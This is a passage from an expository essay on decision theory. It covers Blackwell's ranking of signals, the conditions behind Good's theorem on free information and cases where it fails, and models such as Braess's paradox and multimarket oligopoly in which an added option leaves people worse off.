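Suppose the driller can either have the 80% survey or look for oil seeping to the surface of the south field. He finds a seep half the time if the oil is in the south and never if it is in the north. He should drill south if he finds a seep and north otherwise. The table shows what each signal is worth to drillers with different beliefs.

| Probability of oil in the north | 80% survey | Looking for a seep |
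|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 8.5 |

Neither signal is always better, so neither can be a garbling of the other. A seep proves that the oil is in the south, and adding noise to the survey can't make it proof. But the survey can provide stronger evidence for the north. When it indicates north, the driller's probability that the oil is there rises to 0.857, whereas finding no seep raises it only to 0.75.

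Blackwell gave a simple test for cases like this, with two states and two results for each signal. Each signal can move the agent's probability to one of two values. One signal is at least as good as another exactly when the range between its two values contains the range between the other's. The survey's values are 0.273 and 0.857, and the clerk's are 0.447 and 0.736, so the survey is at least as good as the clerk. The seep's values are 0 and 0.75. Neither its range nor the survey's contains the other, so the test doesn't rank those two signals.

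Blackwell's order is partial: it leaves some pairs of signals unranked because it requires every possible agent to agree on the ranking. Even a poor signal can avoid ranking below a good one if it sometimes gives very strong evidence. Tamuz compares a signal that is right with some fixed probability below 1 with a measurement that has normally distributed errors. The first never dominates the second, however accurate the first is and however noisy the second, because the measurement occasionally gives a reading so extreme that it is stronger evidence than the first signal can ever provide.

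When Blackwell's order does rank the available signals, a researcher can choose a study design before knowing how the results will be used. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people and a gene variant 30%, and she wants to know whether the two are independent or linked to some specified degree. She can test patients or healthy people for the variant, or examine carriers or non-carriers for the disease. Blackwell's analysis implies that she should test patients, because they are the rarest of the four groups. Healthy people are the least informative. Carriers and non-carriers fall in between, but the order does not rank them against each other, so the choice between those two depends on how she will use the answer.

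### Ranking more pairs

Several recent papers rank more signals by using a weaker condition than Blackwell's. *Weighted Garbling* (Kim and Obara, 2024) lets the agent change how often each result occurs before adding noise as usual, as long as the change does not depend on the state.

Suppose one survey is right 70% of the time, and a second is right 80% of the time when it works but gives no result half the time. Blackwell's order cannot rank them. If the two fields are equally likely to have oil, the first survey adds 2 to the driller's expected utility and the second adds 1.5. If the north has oil with probability 0.7, the first survey adds nothing, because the driller can do no better than drill north whatever the result, while the second adds 0.5.

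If the faulty survey worked two thirds of the time instead of half, though, we could turn it into the 70% survey by tossing a coin whenever it broke down. This change multiplies the frequency of each working result by 4/3 and the frequency of breakdowns by 2/3. The 70% survey is therefore a weighted garbling of the faulty one, with these multipliers as the weights. Kim and Obara define the size of the relationship as the smallest possible value of the largest weight, which here is 4/3. They prove that one divided by the size is the share of the other signal's value that the agent is sure to get. The faulty survey thus adds at least three quarters as much as the 70% survey in every decision problem. The 70% survey has no such guarantee relative to the faulty one, since it sometimes adds nothing when the faulty one adds something.

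When there are two states and each signal has finitely many results, checking Kim and Obara's order requires only comparing the most extreme beliefs each signal can produce, as Blackwell did for signals with two results. Their order still cannot rank the 80% survey against looking for a seep. Kim and Obara also show that it matters when an agent can repeat a signal many times, while the state keeps changing, before making one irreversible choice. They compare this to a patient employer who interviews applicants one after another. If one set of interview questions is better in their sense, it leads to a better hire on average when the pool of applicants is large enough.

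Repetition can also make signals comparable when the state stays fixed. Blackwell asked in 1951 whether one signal must be better than another if two independent copies of it are better than two copies of the other. Tamuz notes that Charles Stein found that it need not be. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (2026) presents pairs of signals that Blackwell's order cannot rank at any fixed number of copies but that become rankable when the agent can decide after each result whether to continue.

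Rosenthal (2025), in *Prior-Free Blackwell*, considers someone who sees the whole distribution of results, as she might after surveying a vast number of similar sites. She must choose one act for all of them, and she judges it by the worst case consistent with the data. For her, a table that turns one signal into another may contain negative numbers, which makes the 65% and 80% surveys equally good. If the 65% survey picks north at a share *r* of the sites, the share with oil in the north must be (*r* − 0.35)/0.3, so she can correct for the clerk's errors exactly, which a driller with one site and one report cannot do.

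### What imitation leaves unchanged

By the imitation argument, someone with the better signal can take the same acts in the same states, with the same probabilities, as someone with the worse one. To conclude that she does at least as well, we have to assume that each state is as likely as before and that each act still has the same utility in each state. Good assumes this too in his proof, where he uses the same probabilities and utilities with and without the signal. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) includes part of this condition in its statement of Blackwell's theorem, which covers every loss "that does not depend on the data".

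Suppose instead that the landowners charge a driller 2 more for access if they know he has the 80% survey rather than the clerk's report. The better survey then leaves him with 8 − 2 = 6, less than the 6.5 he would get from the report. He can still privately flip a quarter of the survey's results, but that would leave him with only 4.5, because the landowners would still charge the extra 2.

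## The conditions the proofs depend on

Good's theorem does not protect the driller whose landowners charge him more for having a better survey, because their response breaks one of its conditions. The full list is longer:

- Looking costs nothing.
- The agent's preferences stay fixed, and each act has the same utility in each state whether or not she has looked.
- She updates by conditional probability, so that her new probability for a state is the one she already gave it on the supposition of that result.
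- She is sure that she will later choose whichever act is then best.
- She has a single probability for each event and ranks acts by expected utility.
- Act-state independence holds, meaning that choosing, looking or holding an option does not change the probabilities of the states.

The proof that a larger menu never hurts depends on fewer of these conditions, because an agent who chooses from the menu immediately has no new information to update on and no later choice to plan for.

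### Costs, tastes and later choices

Most costs are easy to deal with. The 80% survey is worth 2 to the driller, so he should refuse it if it costs 3. The effort of thinking is harder to deal with. Savage noticed that his theory, followed fully, requires someone betting on a remote digit of π to calculate it, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. In a draft that Wheeler quotes, Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of calculating, "or would that entail paradox, as I am inclined to believe". Large menus raise the same problem, since the theory assumes that Savage's shopper can sort through all 1,024 plans without effort.

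Information can also spoil what it is about. Suppose you are choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and someone offers to tell you who the murderer is. You should refuse if you like suspense. Schwarz, who adapted the case from Bradley and Steele (2016), counts this as a failure of the theorem in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele think that the information was never free in Good's sense, because reading a mystery when you know the answer is a different act from reading it when you don't. Schwarz has a point, though, because your enjoyment depends on whether you know who the murderer is, not on who it is, and Good's proof does not distinguish between a fact's being true and the agent's knowing it. Either way, the theorem does not cover people who care about what they know as well as what they get.

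Preferences can change between choosing a menu and choosing from it. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song makes sailors jump into the sea. If he sails past unbound, he can stay on board or jump, but if his crew ties him to the mast, he can only stay. He would prefer to listen unbound and stay on board, but he knows the song will make him jump, so he orders the crew to tie him up. Bradley and Steele describe him as playing a game against his future self. Like Row, he gains by losing an act he would otherwise choose.

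Someone can also choose badly without any change in tastes. The driller should ignore the 55% survey, but suppose he knows that once he has a survey he will follow it. He would then find oil 55% of the time instead of 60%, so the free survey would lower his average payoff by 0.5.

### Updating on the right thing

In an example from Pettigrew, you know that the handkerchief in his pocket is rose, teal or ochre, and you think each colour is equally likely. If you ask, he will say "rose or teal" if it is either, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. You can then take a bet that gains 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't. Without asking, you would refuse the bet, because it is worth −1/3 on average. But suppose you respond to his answer by ruling out the colour he didn't mention. You then give teal a probability of 1/2, and the bet seems to be worth 1/2 on average. You therefore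 take it whichever answer he gives, and lose an average of 1/3 by asking.

Both answers are true, but you updated only on what he said and ignored the fact that he said it. He says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre, so if you know his rule, the best plan is to bet after "rose or teal" and refuse after "teal or ochre". That plan is worth 1/3. Good's proof assumes that you update on the fact that he gave the answer he did.

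Some philosophers doubt that people always know exactly what their evidence is. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye describes an unmarked clock with one hand that points to one of four positions, numbered 1 to 4. You can tell the hand's position only to within one place on either side, so if it is at 1, you learn that it is at 4, 1 or 2. One bet gains 0.4 if the position is even and loses 0.6 if it is odd, and another does the reverse. Before looking, you would refuse both. If the hand is at 1, looking makes you think even is twice as likely as odd, so you bet on even and lose. The same thing happens at every position, so you are certain to lose 0.6 if you look. You could avoid this if you knew that your evidence was "4, 1 or 2", because you get that evidence only when the hand is at 1. The example depends on the disputed view that people can have evidence without knowing exactly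 what it is.

Pettigrew explains a 1989 result by the economist John Geanakoplos, who showed that the theorem does not need perfectly tidy evidence. It still holds if the evidence is true, if learning something always includes learning that you have learned it, and if, for any two pieces of evidence you might get, either they exclude each other or one implies the other. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to a method of updating on evidence that is itself uncertain.

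### When looking changes the odds

Act-state independence is the condition that fails in the T/B game, and it can also fail for an agent who has no opponent. Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician, gives a simple example in the SIPTA summer-school slides *Conditional probabilities and the value of information* (2022). A state has a probability of 0.75, and you can take a bet that pays 1 if it occurs. You can first look at a signal unrelated to the state, but choosing to look lowers the state's probability to 0.60. The bet is therefore worth 0.75 if you don't look and 0.60 if you do, whatever you see.

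Suppose a cook can bet that her soufflé will rise. She can also open the oven door to check whether the light inside works. Doing so tells her nothing about the soufflé but lets heat out, and ignoring what she learns about the light won't restore the heat.

In Good's proof, the probability of a state for an agent who doesn't look is the sum of the joint probabilities of that state and each result. Here that sum is 0.60, but the probability for a cook who leaves the door shut is 0.75. The theorem still holds for a cook who has already opened the door, since by then using what she sees can't hurt her.

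A good enough signal could make opening the door worthwhile. Suppose she can bet for or against the soufflé, winning 1 if she is right, and that a look inside is equally likely to predict the result correctly whichever way the soufflé turns out. Once the door is open, she can win 60% of the time without the signal, so it helps her only if it is right more often than that. To make up for the lost heat, it has to be right more than 75% of the time.

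Holding an option can have the same kind of effect. A camper who keeps food in her tent can choose whether to eat it at midnight, but a bear may smell it either way, so she may be worse off than if she had no food there.

The theorem still doesn't apply if we redescribe the states to restore act-state independence. Suppose the soufflé will rise whether or not the door opens (probability 0.60), will rise only if the door stays shut (0.15), or won't rise at all (0.25). Opening the door doesn't change which of these is true. But in the second state, the bet pays 1 if the cook leaves the door shut and 0 if she opens it. The bet's utility in that state therefore depends on whether she looks, which violates another of Good's conditions, and looking still lowers her expected utility by 0.15.

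Decision theorists call it moral hazard when someone can influence the events she is betting on, and they usually regard such cases as incompatible with Savage's framework. Baccelli's (2019) *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* argues that the two can be compatible for the purpose of describing the bettor's behaviour. Even if that is right, fitting the cook into the framework would not make it safe for her to open the door.

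### Predictors

Someone who predicts an agent's choice can also respond to it in advance. In one of Schwarz's cases, a reliable predictor has filled two boxes according to whether she expected you to look out of the window to check for rain. If she expected you to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she didn't, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. You think the two predictions are equally likely.

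If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you look, you will conclude that the predictor probably expected you to, and you will take the black box, which is worth only $0.50 by your present probabilities. So you should not look, even though the weather has no bearing on the money. Schwarz uses causal decision theory here, which judges an act by what it would cause, and looking cannot change what is already in the boxes. We get the same advice by comparing how people fare. If the predictor is never wrong, people who look leave with $1 and people who don't look leave with $2.

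In another of his cases, the contents of two boxes depend on your disposition. A psychologist has worked out which box you would pick if you had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that box and nothing in the other. Someone offers you a note about which box holds the money, and you are 90% confident that it is right. You get $1 if you don't read the note, but only $0.90 on average if you do, because you will take the box it names.

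In Good's proof, the value of choosing without the signal is the expected utility of the best single act. The psychologist has put $1 in whichever box you would pick. If you have no idea which box that is, each box on its own is worth $0.50, and the note seems to be worth $0.40. But picking for yourself is worth $1, because you will pick the box with the money.

Schwarz also adapts Newcomb's problem, in which a clear box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. A predictor puts in the million only if she expects you to take the closed box alone. Now suppose you can look inside the closed box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this into account. Whatever you saw, you would do better to take both boxes, so if she expected you to look, she left the closed box empty. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what you would expect to get on learning that you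 had done it, so it recommends not looking. A causal decision theorist would take both boxes anyway and so gains nothing by looking.

Pettigrew reports a theorem that Michael Nielsen published in 2024 about decision theories that adjust an agent's probabilities on the supposition that she performs an act. It shows that free information can hurt under any such theory outside a particular family of causal decision theories. The theorem is consistent with the window case because it compares choices made with and without information and leaves out any effect of the decision to look.

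### Alone and in company

Good's theorem can fail even for people who decide alone. Wheeler argues this from imprecise probabilities, but the cook is a simpler example, since she has the kitchen to herself and is still worse off for looking. Conversely, if the landowners around a driller never learn of his survey, he is as safe as if he were alone.

Extra options or information can therefore hurt an agent only if the world responds to her having them, however many other agents there are. Other agents matter because they often have both the ability to notice what she has or knows and a reason to respond to it.

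### Imprecise probabilities

Good's theorem can also fail when the world does not respond. Many philosophers think a rational person need not have an exact probability for every event, and they represent her beliefs by a set of probabilities. In an example from Bradley and Steele, two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how the colours are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. You can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. However the colours are divided, the probability of black is exactly 1/2, so the bet has an expected value of 1.

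Now suppose you can find out which urn the marble comes from. If it is X, the probability of black is the share of black marbles in X, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The same goes for Y. Either answer therefore widens your probability of black from exactly 1/2 to that whole range, an effect known as dilation. The bet's expected utility could then be anywhere from −1 to 3.

Under a cautious rule called gamma-maximin, you choose the act whose lowest possible expected utility is highest. After learning the urn you would refuse the bet, since 0 is better than −1. You can foresee this, so you would pay any amount below 1 to avoid finding out.

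A seemingly irrelevant coin toss can cause dilation. In Wheeler's example, which comes from Seidenfeld, you put the probability that Germany will win the next World Cup somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. Let *F* be the event that Germany wins and a fair coin lands heads, or Germany doesn't win and the coin lands tails. If *p* is the probability that Germany wins, the probability of *F* is *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)/2, which is 1/2 whatever *p* is. But once you see heads, *F* is just the event that Germany wins, so its probability now ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Tails has the same effect.

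You have to choose between a bet that gains €1 if *F* occurs and loses €1 otherwise, and a certain loss of €0.50. Before seeing the coin, you would take the bet, which is worth 0. After seeing it, the bet's lowest expected value is −€0.80, so under gamma-maximin you would accept the certain loss.

### Other attitudes to risk

The independence axiom of expected utility theory says that if you prefer *a* to *b*, you should also prefer "*a* if *E* happens, otherwise *c*" to "*b* if *E* happens, otherwise *c*". In 1988 Peter Wakker argued that people who violate this axiom will sometimes refuse free information, and Ye summarizes the argument. Suppose you prefer *b* to *a*, but prefer the first of these gambles to the second. If you find out whether *E* happens before choosing, you will pick *b* whenever it does, which gives you the second gamble. You prefer the first, so you refuse to find out.

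The economist Maurice Allais thought that many people have preferences like these and that they are rational. In his example, which Pettigrew sets out, you hold one of 100 lottery tickets and face two separate choices:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1: safe | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| Choice 1: risky | £1m | £0 | £5m |
| Choice 2: safe | £0 | £1m | £1m |
| Choice 2: risky | £0 | £0 | £5m |

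Many people choose the safe option in Choice 1 and the risky one in Choice 2. But if you learned that your ticket was one of the last eleven, the two choices would be identical. If you would then play safe, you should avoid this information in Choice 2, because it would make you give up the gamble you now prefer. If you would then gamble, you should avoid it in Choice 1.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows such preferences. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares probabilities, for example, a half chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of it. Ye applies this function to two lotteries:

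| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Risky | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The safe lottery is worth (1/2)² + (1/6)², or about 0.28. The risky one is worth −1 + (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)², or about 0.14, so without information the agent chooses the safe one. Suppose she can first learn whether State 3 holds. If it does, both lotteries pay 0. If it doesn't, the safe lottery is worth 1.11 and the risky one 1.22, so she takes the risky one. Before looking, she therefore values choosing with the information at 0.14 and choosing without it at 0.28. An expected-utility maximizer would take the risky lottery with or without the information.

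Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) concludes that gathering evidence can be a bad means to an agent's ends when the possible gains don't make up for the risk of misleading evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even by epistemic standards, which concern only how well we form beliefs.

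None of this affects an agent who chooses at once from a larger menu, because the menu proof works whatever number she uses to rank acts.

### Is it irrational to refuse?

Some philosophers treat these failures as a reason to reject the theories that produce them. Ye cites Wakker and Rachael Briggs as examples. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies to Briggs and Pettigrew that people who follow her theory are rational. Good's theorem can't settle this dispute, because it assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. Critics need a separate reason to think that refusing free information is irrational.

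Bradley and Steele argue that a sensible person would ignore unhelpful evidence rather than pay to avoid it. They still keep imprecise probabilities but give up gamma-maximin. Their preferred rule excludes an act only if some other act is better according to every probability in the set. They prove that this rule always permits learning, though it may also permit refusing to learn.

Their proof treats the set of probabilities as a committee whose members have one probability each. By Good's theorem, every member would do at least as well by learning if she could make the later choice herself, and whatever act she would choose, the committee might choose it too. A member who thinks that all the black marbles are in X would bet if the draw is from X and refuse if it is from Y, and this plan is worth 1.5 to her. But she does not know what the committee will do, so learning could be worth −0.5,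 0, 1 or 1.5. Not learning is worth 1, so neither option is clearly better for her.

This guarantee is weaker than Good's, because someone who follows the rule may still pay to avoid learning which urn it is. Bradley and Steele accept this and argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities does better.

Ye defends a stronger guarantee, that more evidence is never worse for someone who is certain to follow whichever available plan looked best beforehand. The agent with the two lotteries can look and still play safe, and the person with the urns can learn which urn it is and still bet. This argument uses the menu of plans again and does not require expected utility. But following the plan may require the agent to choose an act that by then looks worse, such as a lottery worth 1.11 over one worth 1.22. Row faced a similar temptation to abandon T, but she also had to convince Column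 that she would resist it, while an agent alone only has to carry out her plan. Sticking to a plan would not help the cook, because nothing she does after opening the door will recover the 0.15 she lost by opening it.

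## Models in which an added option leaves people worse off

An option can do harm even when its owner ignores it, because other people may still respond to it. This can happen through at least three mechanisms. Many people may get the same option and crowd one another, a rival may respond to what one agent can now do, or a larger stock of goods may lower their price. The mechanisms differ in who has to react, what they react to, and whether the owner would want to be rid of the option.

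### A free road that slows everyone down

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published the best-known example of crowding in 1968. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005) is the English translation of his paper. In a common version of the example, 4,000 people drive from Start to End every morning through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The roads from Start to B and from A to End are wide, and each takes 45 minutes however many cars use it.

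Each route has one narrow road and one wide one. If more drivers went through A than through B, the route through A would be slower and some of them would switch, so 2,000 take each route. Every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. A driver can take the narrow road to A, cross to B, and take the other narrow road to End. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, which is less than 45. So each driver does best to use both narrow roads whatever the others do, and every trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Both old routes are still open, but a driver who returned to one would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

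If the city let only one driver use the link, her trip would take about 40 minutes instead of 65. The table shows what happens if the city issues more permits and the remaining drivers split evenly between the old routes.

| Drivers with a permit | Their trip (minutes) | Everyone else's trip | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
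| 2,500 | 65 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

A permit saves its holder time in every row of the table. With 500 permits it saves her 22.5 minutes, and with 4,000 it still cuts her trip from 85 minutes to 80. Every driver would therefore want compensation for giving up her own permit, but would give up as much as 15 minutes a day to have the link closed to everyone. Unlike Row in the game with T and B, who could gain by destroying her own extra act, a driver gains only if the other drivers lose their permits.

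On his web page *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, Braess writes that this is "not a real paradox" but only counterintuitive, because an equilibrium need not be an optimum. A planner who could assign a route to every car would be a lone decision-maker with a larger menu, so by the menu proof the added link could not leave her worse off. She would send 500 cars over it and lower the average travel time slightly, to 64.7 minutes. When drivers choose their own routes, the result is the one in the last row of the table.

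They can get there without knowing anything about one another's options, because each driver only has to respond to travel times. Even objects that respond only to force can behave the same way. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) describes a device that Cohen and Horowitz built from springs and strings. A spring hangs from a support, a short string joins it to a second spring, and the second spring carries a weight. Two longer strings hang slack, one from the support to the top of the lower spring and the other from the bottom of the upper spring to the weight. Cutting the short string makes the weight rise, because each spring carried the whole weight before the cut and carries only half of it once the longer strings pull tight. In the same way, each narrow road carries half the traffic when the link is closed.

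### How bad the crowding can get

The harm depends on how many people are driving. With the same roads, the trip times are:

| Drivers | Without the link (minutes) | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 | 40 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 |
| 4,500 | 67.5 | 90 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 90 |

The link helps everyone when there are fewer than 3,000 drivers and makes trips longer only when there are between 3,000 and 9,000. The proportional increase is largest at 4,500 drivers, when every trip takes a third longer than it would without the link. Above 4,500, some drivers return to the wide roads, which keeps the trip at 90 minutes, and by 9,000 nobody uses the link.

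Roughgarden and Tardos studied networks of any size in which each road's travel time is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its traffic. They proved that the total travel time in equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the lowest total that any assignment of routes could achieve. The old routes remain available after a new road opens, so the old equilibrium is one of these possible assignments. Opening a road can therefore increase the total travel time in equilibrium by at most a third.

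Their proof adds the traffic in two halves. In this example, 4,000 drivers travel with the link open, and their trips take a total of 4,000 × 80 = 320,000 minutes.

1. Suppose a road with *x* cars takes *ax* + *b* minutes. Its cars spend *ax*² + *bx* minutes on it altogether, so one more car adds about 2*ax* + *b* to the total. That is the new driver's own time, *ax* + *b*, plus the delay of *ax* that she causes to others.

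2. If we halve the traffic, one more car adds 2*a*(*x*/2) + *b* = *ax* + *b*. This is exactly what a driver experiences on that road at full traffic. In equilibrium no driver has a quicker route, so at half traffic no change of route can lower the total. Half the equilibrium traffic on every road is therefore the best possible arrangement for half the drivers.

3. Halving the traffic halves the number of drivers and at most halves the time each road takes, so this arrangement costs at least a quarter of the equilibrium total. Here 2,000 drivers take 40 minutes each, or 80,000 minutes.

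4. Now add the other 2,000 drivers in any way at all. By step 2, each adds at least 80 minutes to the total, and later ones may add more. They add at least 160,000 minutes, which is half the equilibrium total.

5. Any arrangement of all the drivers therefore costs at least 80,000 + 160,000 = 240,000 minutes, or three quarters of the equilibrium total.

Under the bound, the average trip could be as short as 60 minutes, but the planner's best arrangement takes 64.7. The same theorem applies to the springs, so cutting any set of strings and springs can reduce the weight's distance from the support by at most a quarter.

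If travel times rise more steeply than this, Roughgarden and Tardos show that no fixed ratio limits how much worse the equilibrium can be than the best assignment. For example, the wide roads might take an hour, and the narrow roads almost no time until nearly everyone is on them, when they take an hour too. Opening the link then lengthens the trip from about one hour to two. A weaker guarantee still holds as long as more traffic never makes a road faster. Drivers who choose their own routes spend no more time in total than twice as many drivers would under a planner's best arrangement.

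Improving an existing road, like adding a new one, can make trips longer. In an example from Igal Milchtaich's *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium*, a trip takes 20 minutes when one road is so slow that nobody uses it. Improving that road lengthens every driver's trip to 21 minutes, much as a subsidy hurt the player in Seeman's game.

### How common the paradox is

The problem Braess described may not be rare in real networks, even if he chose his numbers carefully. *The Prevalence of Braess' Paradox* (Steinberg and Zangwill, 1983) gives conditions under which a new route makes everyone's trip longer. It concludes that, under assumptions Steinberg and Zangwill consider reasonable, the paradox is "about as likely to occur as not occur". That estimate depends heavily on the assumptions, so a city can learn little from it about any particular road.

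In 2006, Valiant and Roughgarden studied large networks with random connections and travel times. They proved that, as such a network grows, it becomes almost certain that, for some amount of traffic, closing some set of roads would shorten every trip by a constant factor. Chung, Young and Zhao, in *Braess's Paradox in Expanders*, extended this result to expanders, a much wider class of networks in which any group of junctions that isn't too large has many neighbours outside the group. The internet and power grids have this property, and so do some networks with only a few connections at each junction.

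The proofs rely on the fact that a large, well-connected network has so many routes across its centre that crossing it takes almost no time. The centre therefore acts like the zero-delay link in Braess's network, and the slow parts of a trip are near the start and the destination. *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (2026) cites this similarity as a reason to keep using Braess's small network as a benchmark.

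Under both theorems, the paradox occurs at *some* level of traffic, but that may not be the level a city has on a normal morning. On Braess's roads, it would not occur in a town of 2,000 drivers. Chung and colleagues also assume that the start and the destination have roughly the same number of connections.

Chung and colleagues report that Milchtaich proved the paradox never occurs between two points if the network of two-way roads between them can be built by repeatedly joining pieces end to end or side by side. In any other network, some choice of travel times produces it. When travel times can rise steeply with traffic, no fast algorithm can always find a set of roads to close that comes anywhere near the best one, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

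### A new market that strengthens a rival

Crowding requires many people to have the same option, but a firm can also lose when it alone gains an option, if a competitor adjusts to it. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) studies firms that sell in more than one market. Selling in a second market can change a firm's cost of supplying the first, and its competitors in the first market may then change their plans.

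Suppose two firms make cement for the same town. The price in the town is 200 minus the total number of units the two firms sell there. Making *q* units costs a firm *q*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last, with the *q*th unit costing about *q*. In equilibrium, each firm sells 50 units at a price of 100 and earns a profit of 3,750, which is 5,000 in revenue minus 1,250 in costs.

Then the first firm gets access to a distant city, where it can sell as much as it likes at 60. This looks profitable, because its next unit costs only about 50 to make. But sales to the city raise the cost of every further unit, which gives the firm reason to sell less at home. Its rival sees this and expands.

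| | Home sales | Rival's home sales | City sales | Home price | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the city | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 3,750 |
| Access, if the rival didn't respond | 45 | 50 | 15 | 105 | 3,825 |
| Access, in equilibrium | 44 | 52 | 16 | 104 | 3,736 |

The city is worth 75 to the firm if its rival does not respond. The rival's response costs the firm 89, leaving it 14 worse off. The rival's profit rises from 3,750 to 4,056.

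Once the rival has planned on 52 units, staying out of the city wouldn't help, because the firm could then earn only about 3,651 at home. The firm would earn 3,800 if it sold in the city and both firms kept their home sales at 50, but it can't credibly promise to keep its own at 50, just as Row couldn't credibly promise to play T. So the firm would pay up to 14 to be shut out of the city, provided its rival could see that it was. If the city price were above about 61.6 instead of 60, access would be worth having despite the rival's response.

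The rival's response doesn't always hurt. Bulow and colleagues show that the effect depends on whether selling in the new market raises or lowers the cost of supplying the old one, and on how the rival reacts to more aggressive play, meaning a lower price or a larger quantity. Economists call the firms' strategies strategic substitutes if aggressive play by one firm makes aggressive play less profitable for the other, and strategic complements if it makes it more profitable. The cement firms' quantities are strategic substitutes. Prices are often strategic complements, because a firm can afford to charge more when its competitor does.

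| Effect of the new market on costs in the old one | Strategic substitutes | Strategic complements |
|---|---|---|
| Raises them | Rival becomes more aggressive | Rival becomes less aggressive |
| Lowers them | Rival becomes less aggressive | Rival becomes more aggressive |

If the two cement firms competed on price, for instance, access to the city could lead the first firm to charge more at home, and its rival might raise its price as well. The first firm would then gain both from selling in the city and from its rival's higher price at home.

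In *Strategic investment, multimarket interaction and competitive advantage*, Ritz (2014) applies this kind of analysis to natural gas. He finds that a firm focused on a single market can have an advantage over one that serves several, even without a better product or lower costs. A firm that can't sell elsewhere competes harder in its one market, and its rivals take this into account when they plan.

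### An option that nobody uses

The cement firm uses its added option when it sells in the city, and Row uses hers when she plays B. But an added option can hurt its owner even if she never uses it.

Ben must either trust Anna or pre-empt her, for example by breaking off relations or striking first. Both get 2 if he trusts her and 0 if he pre-empts. Anna has no decision to make, so Ben trusts her.

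Now Anna gains the ability to attack Ben after he has trusted her.

| What happens | Anna gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ben trusts, Anna doesn't attack | 2 | 2 |
| Ben trusts, Anna attacks | 3 | −1 |
| Ben pre-empts | 0 | 0 |

If Ben trusts Anna, she will attack, because attacking gives her 3 instead of 2. Ben would then get −1, so he pre-empts and both get 0. Anna never attacks, so the only visible sign of her option to attack is Ben's decision to pre-empt. The option still lowers her payoff from 2 to 0, and she would give up almost 2 to have Ben see it removed. If Ben never found out about the option, he would trust her and she would get 3.

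Being decent would help Anna only if Ben could tell that she was. Suppose she would never attack, but Ben thinks she would with probability *p*. Trusting her is then worth 2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p* to him, so he pre-empts if *p* is above 2/3. The more damage an attack would do, the less suspicion it takes to make him pre-empt. If he would lose 18 in an attack instead of 1, he pre-empts once *p* is above 1/10, and if he would lose 198, once *p* is above 1/100. An agent with a very destructive ability that she has no wish to use can therefore lose a great deal by having it, because others would have to be almost certain of her intentions before they would trust her.

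Only Ben has to react here, and he reacts to his belief about what Anna can do and would want to do. Crowding works differently. Drivers on the narrow roads respond to cars that are actually there, so a link slows them down only if someone uses it.

### Goods that lower their own price

An agent can also lose by owning more, even when no rival is thinking about the agent's plans. Aumann and Peleg (1974), in *A note on Gale's example*, showed that a trader can gain by throwing away some of his goods before the market opens. In the example, by the mathematician David Gale, a trader gains by giving goods away.

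In a small market of this kind, a baker has 20 loaves and no cheese, and a cheesemaker has 10 cheeses and no bread. The baker wants bread and cheese in equal amounts, and a loaf without a matching cheese is no use to him. If the cheesemaker ends up with *x* loaves and *y* cheeses, her utility is −1/*x* − 1/*y*, so she badly wants some of each but soon gains little from more. Both take the market price as given, and the price settles where the total amounts they want equal the amounts that exist.

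| | Baker starts with 20 loaves | Baker starts with 10 loaves |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a loaf, in cheeses | 0.17 | 1 |
| Baker ends with | 2.93 loaves, 2.93 cheeses | 5 loaves, 5 cheeses |
| Cheesemaker ends with | 17.07 loaves, 7.07 cheeses | 5 loaves, 5 cheeses |

If the baker burns half his bread, he ends up with more bread to eat and more cheese. With all 20 loaves, he has to sell 17 of them for fewer than three cheeses. The cheesemaker is worse off after the fire, because she loses most of her cheap bread.

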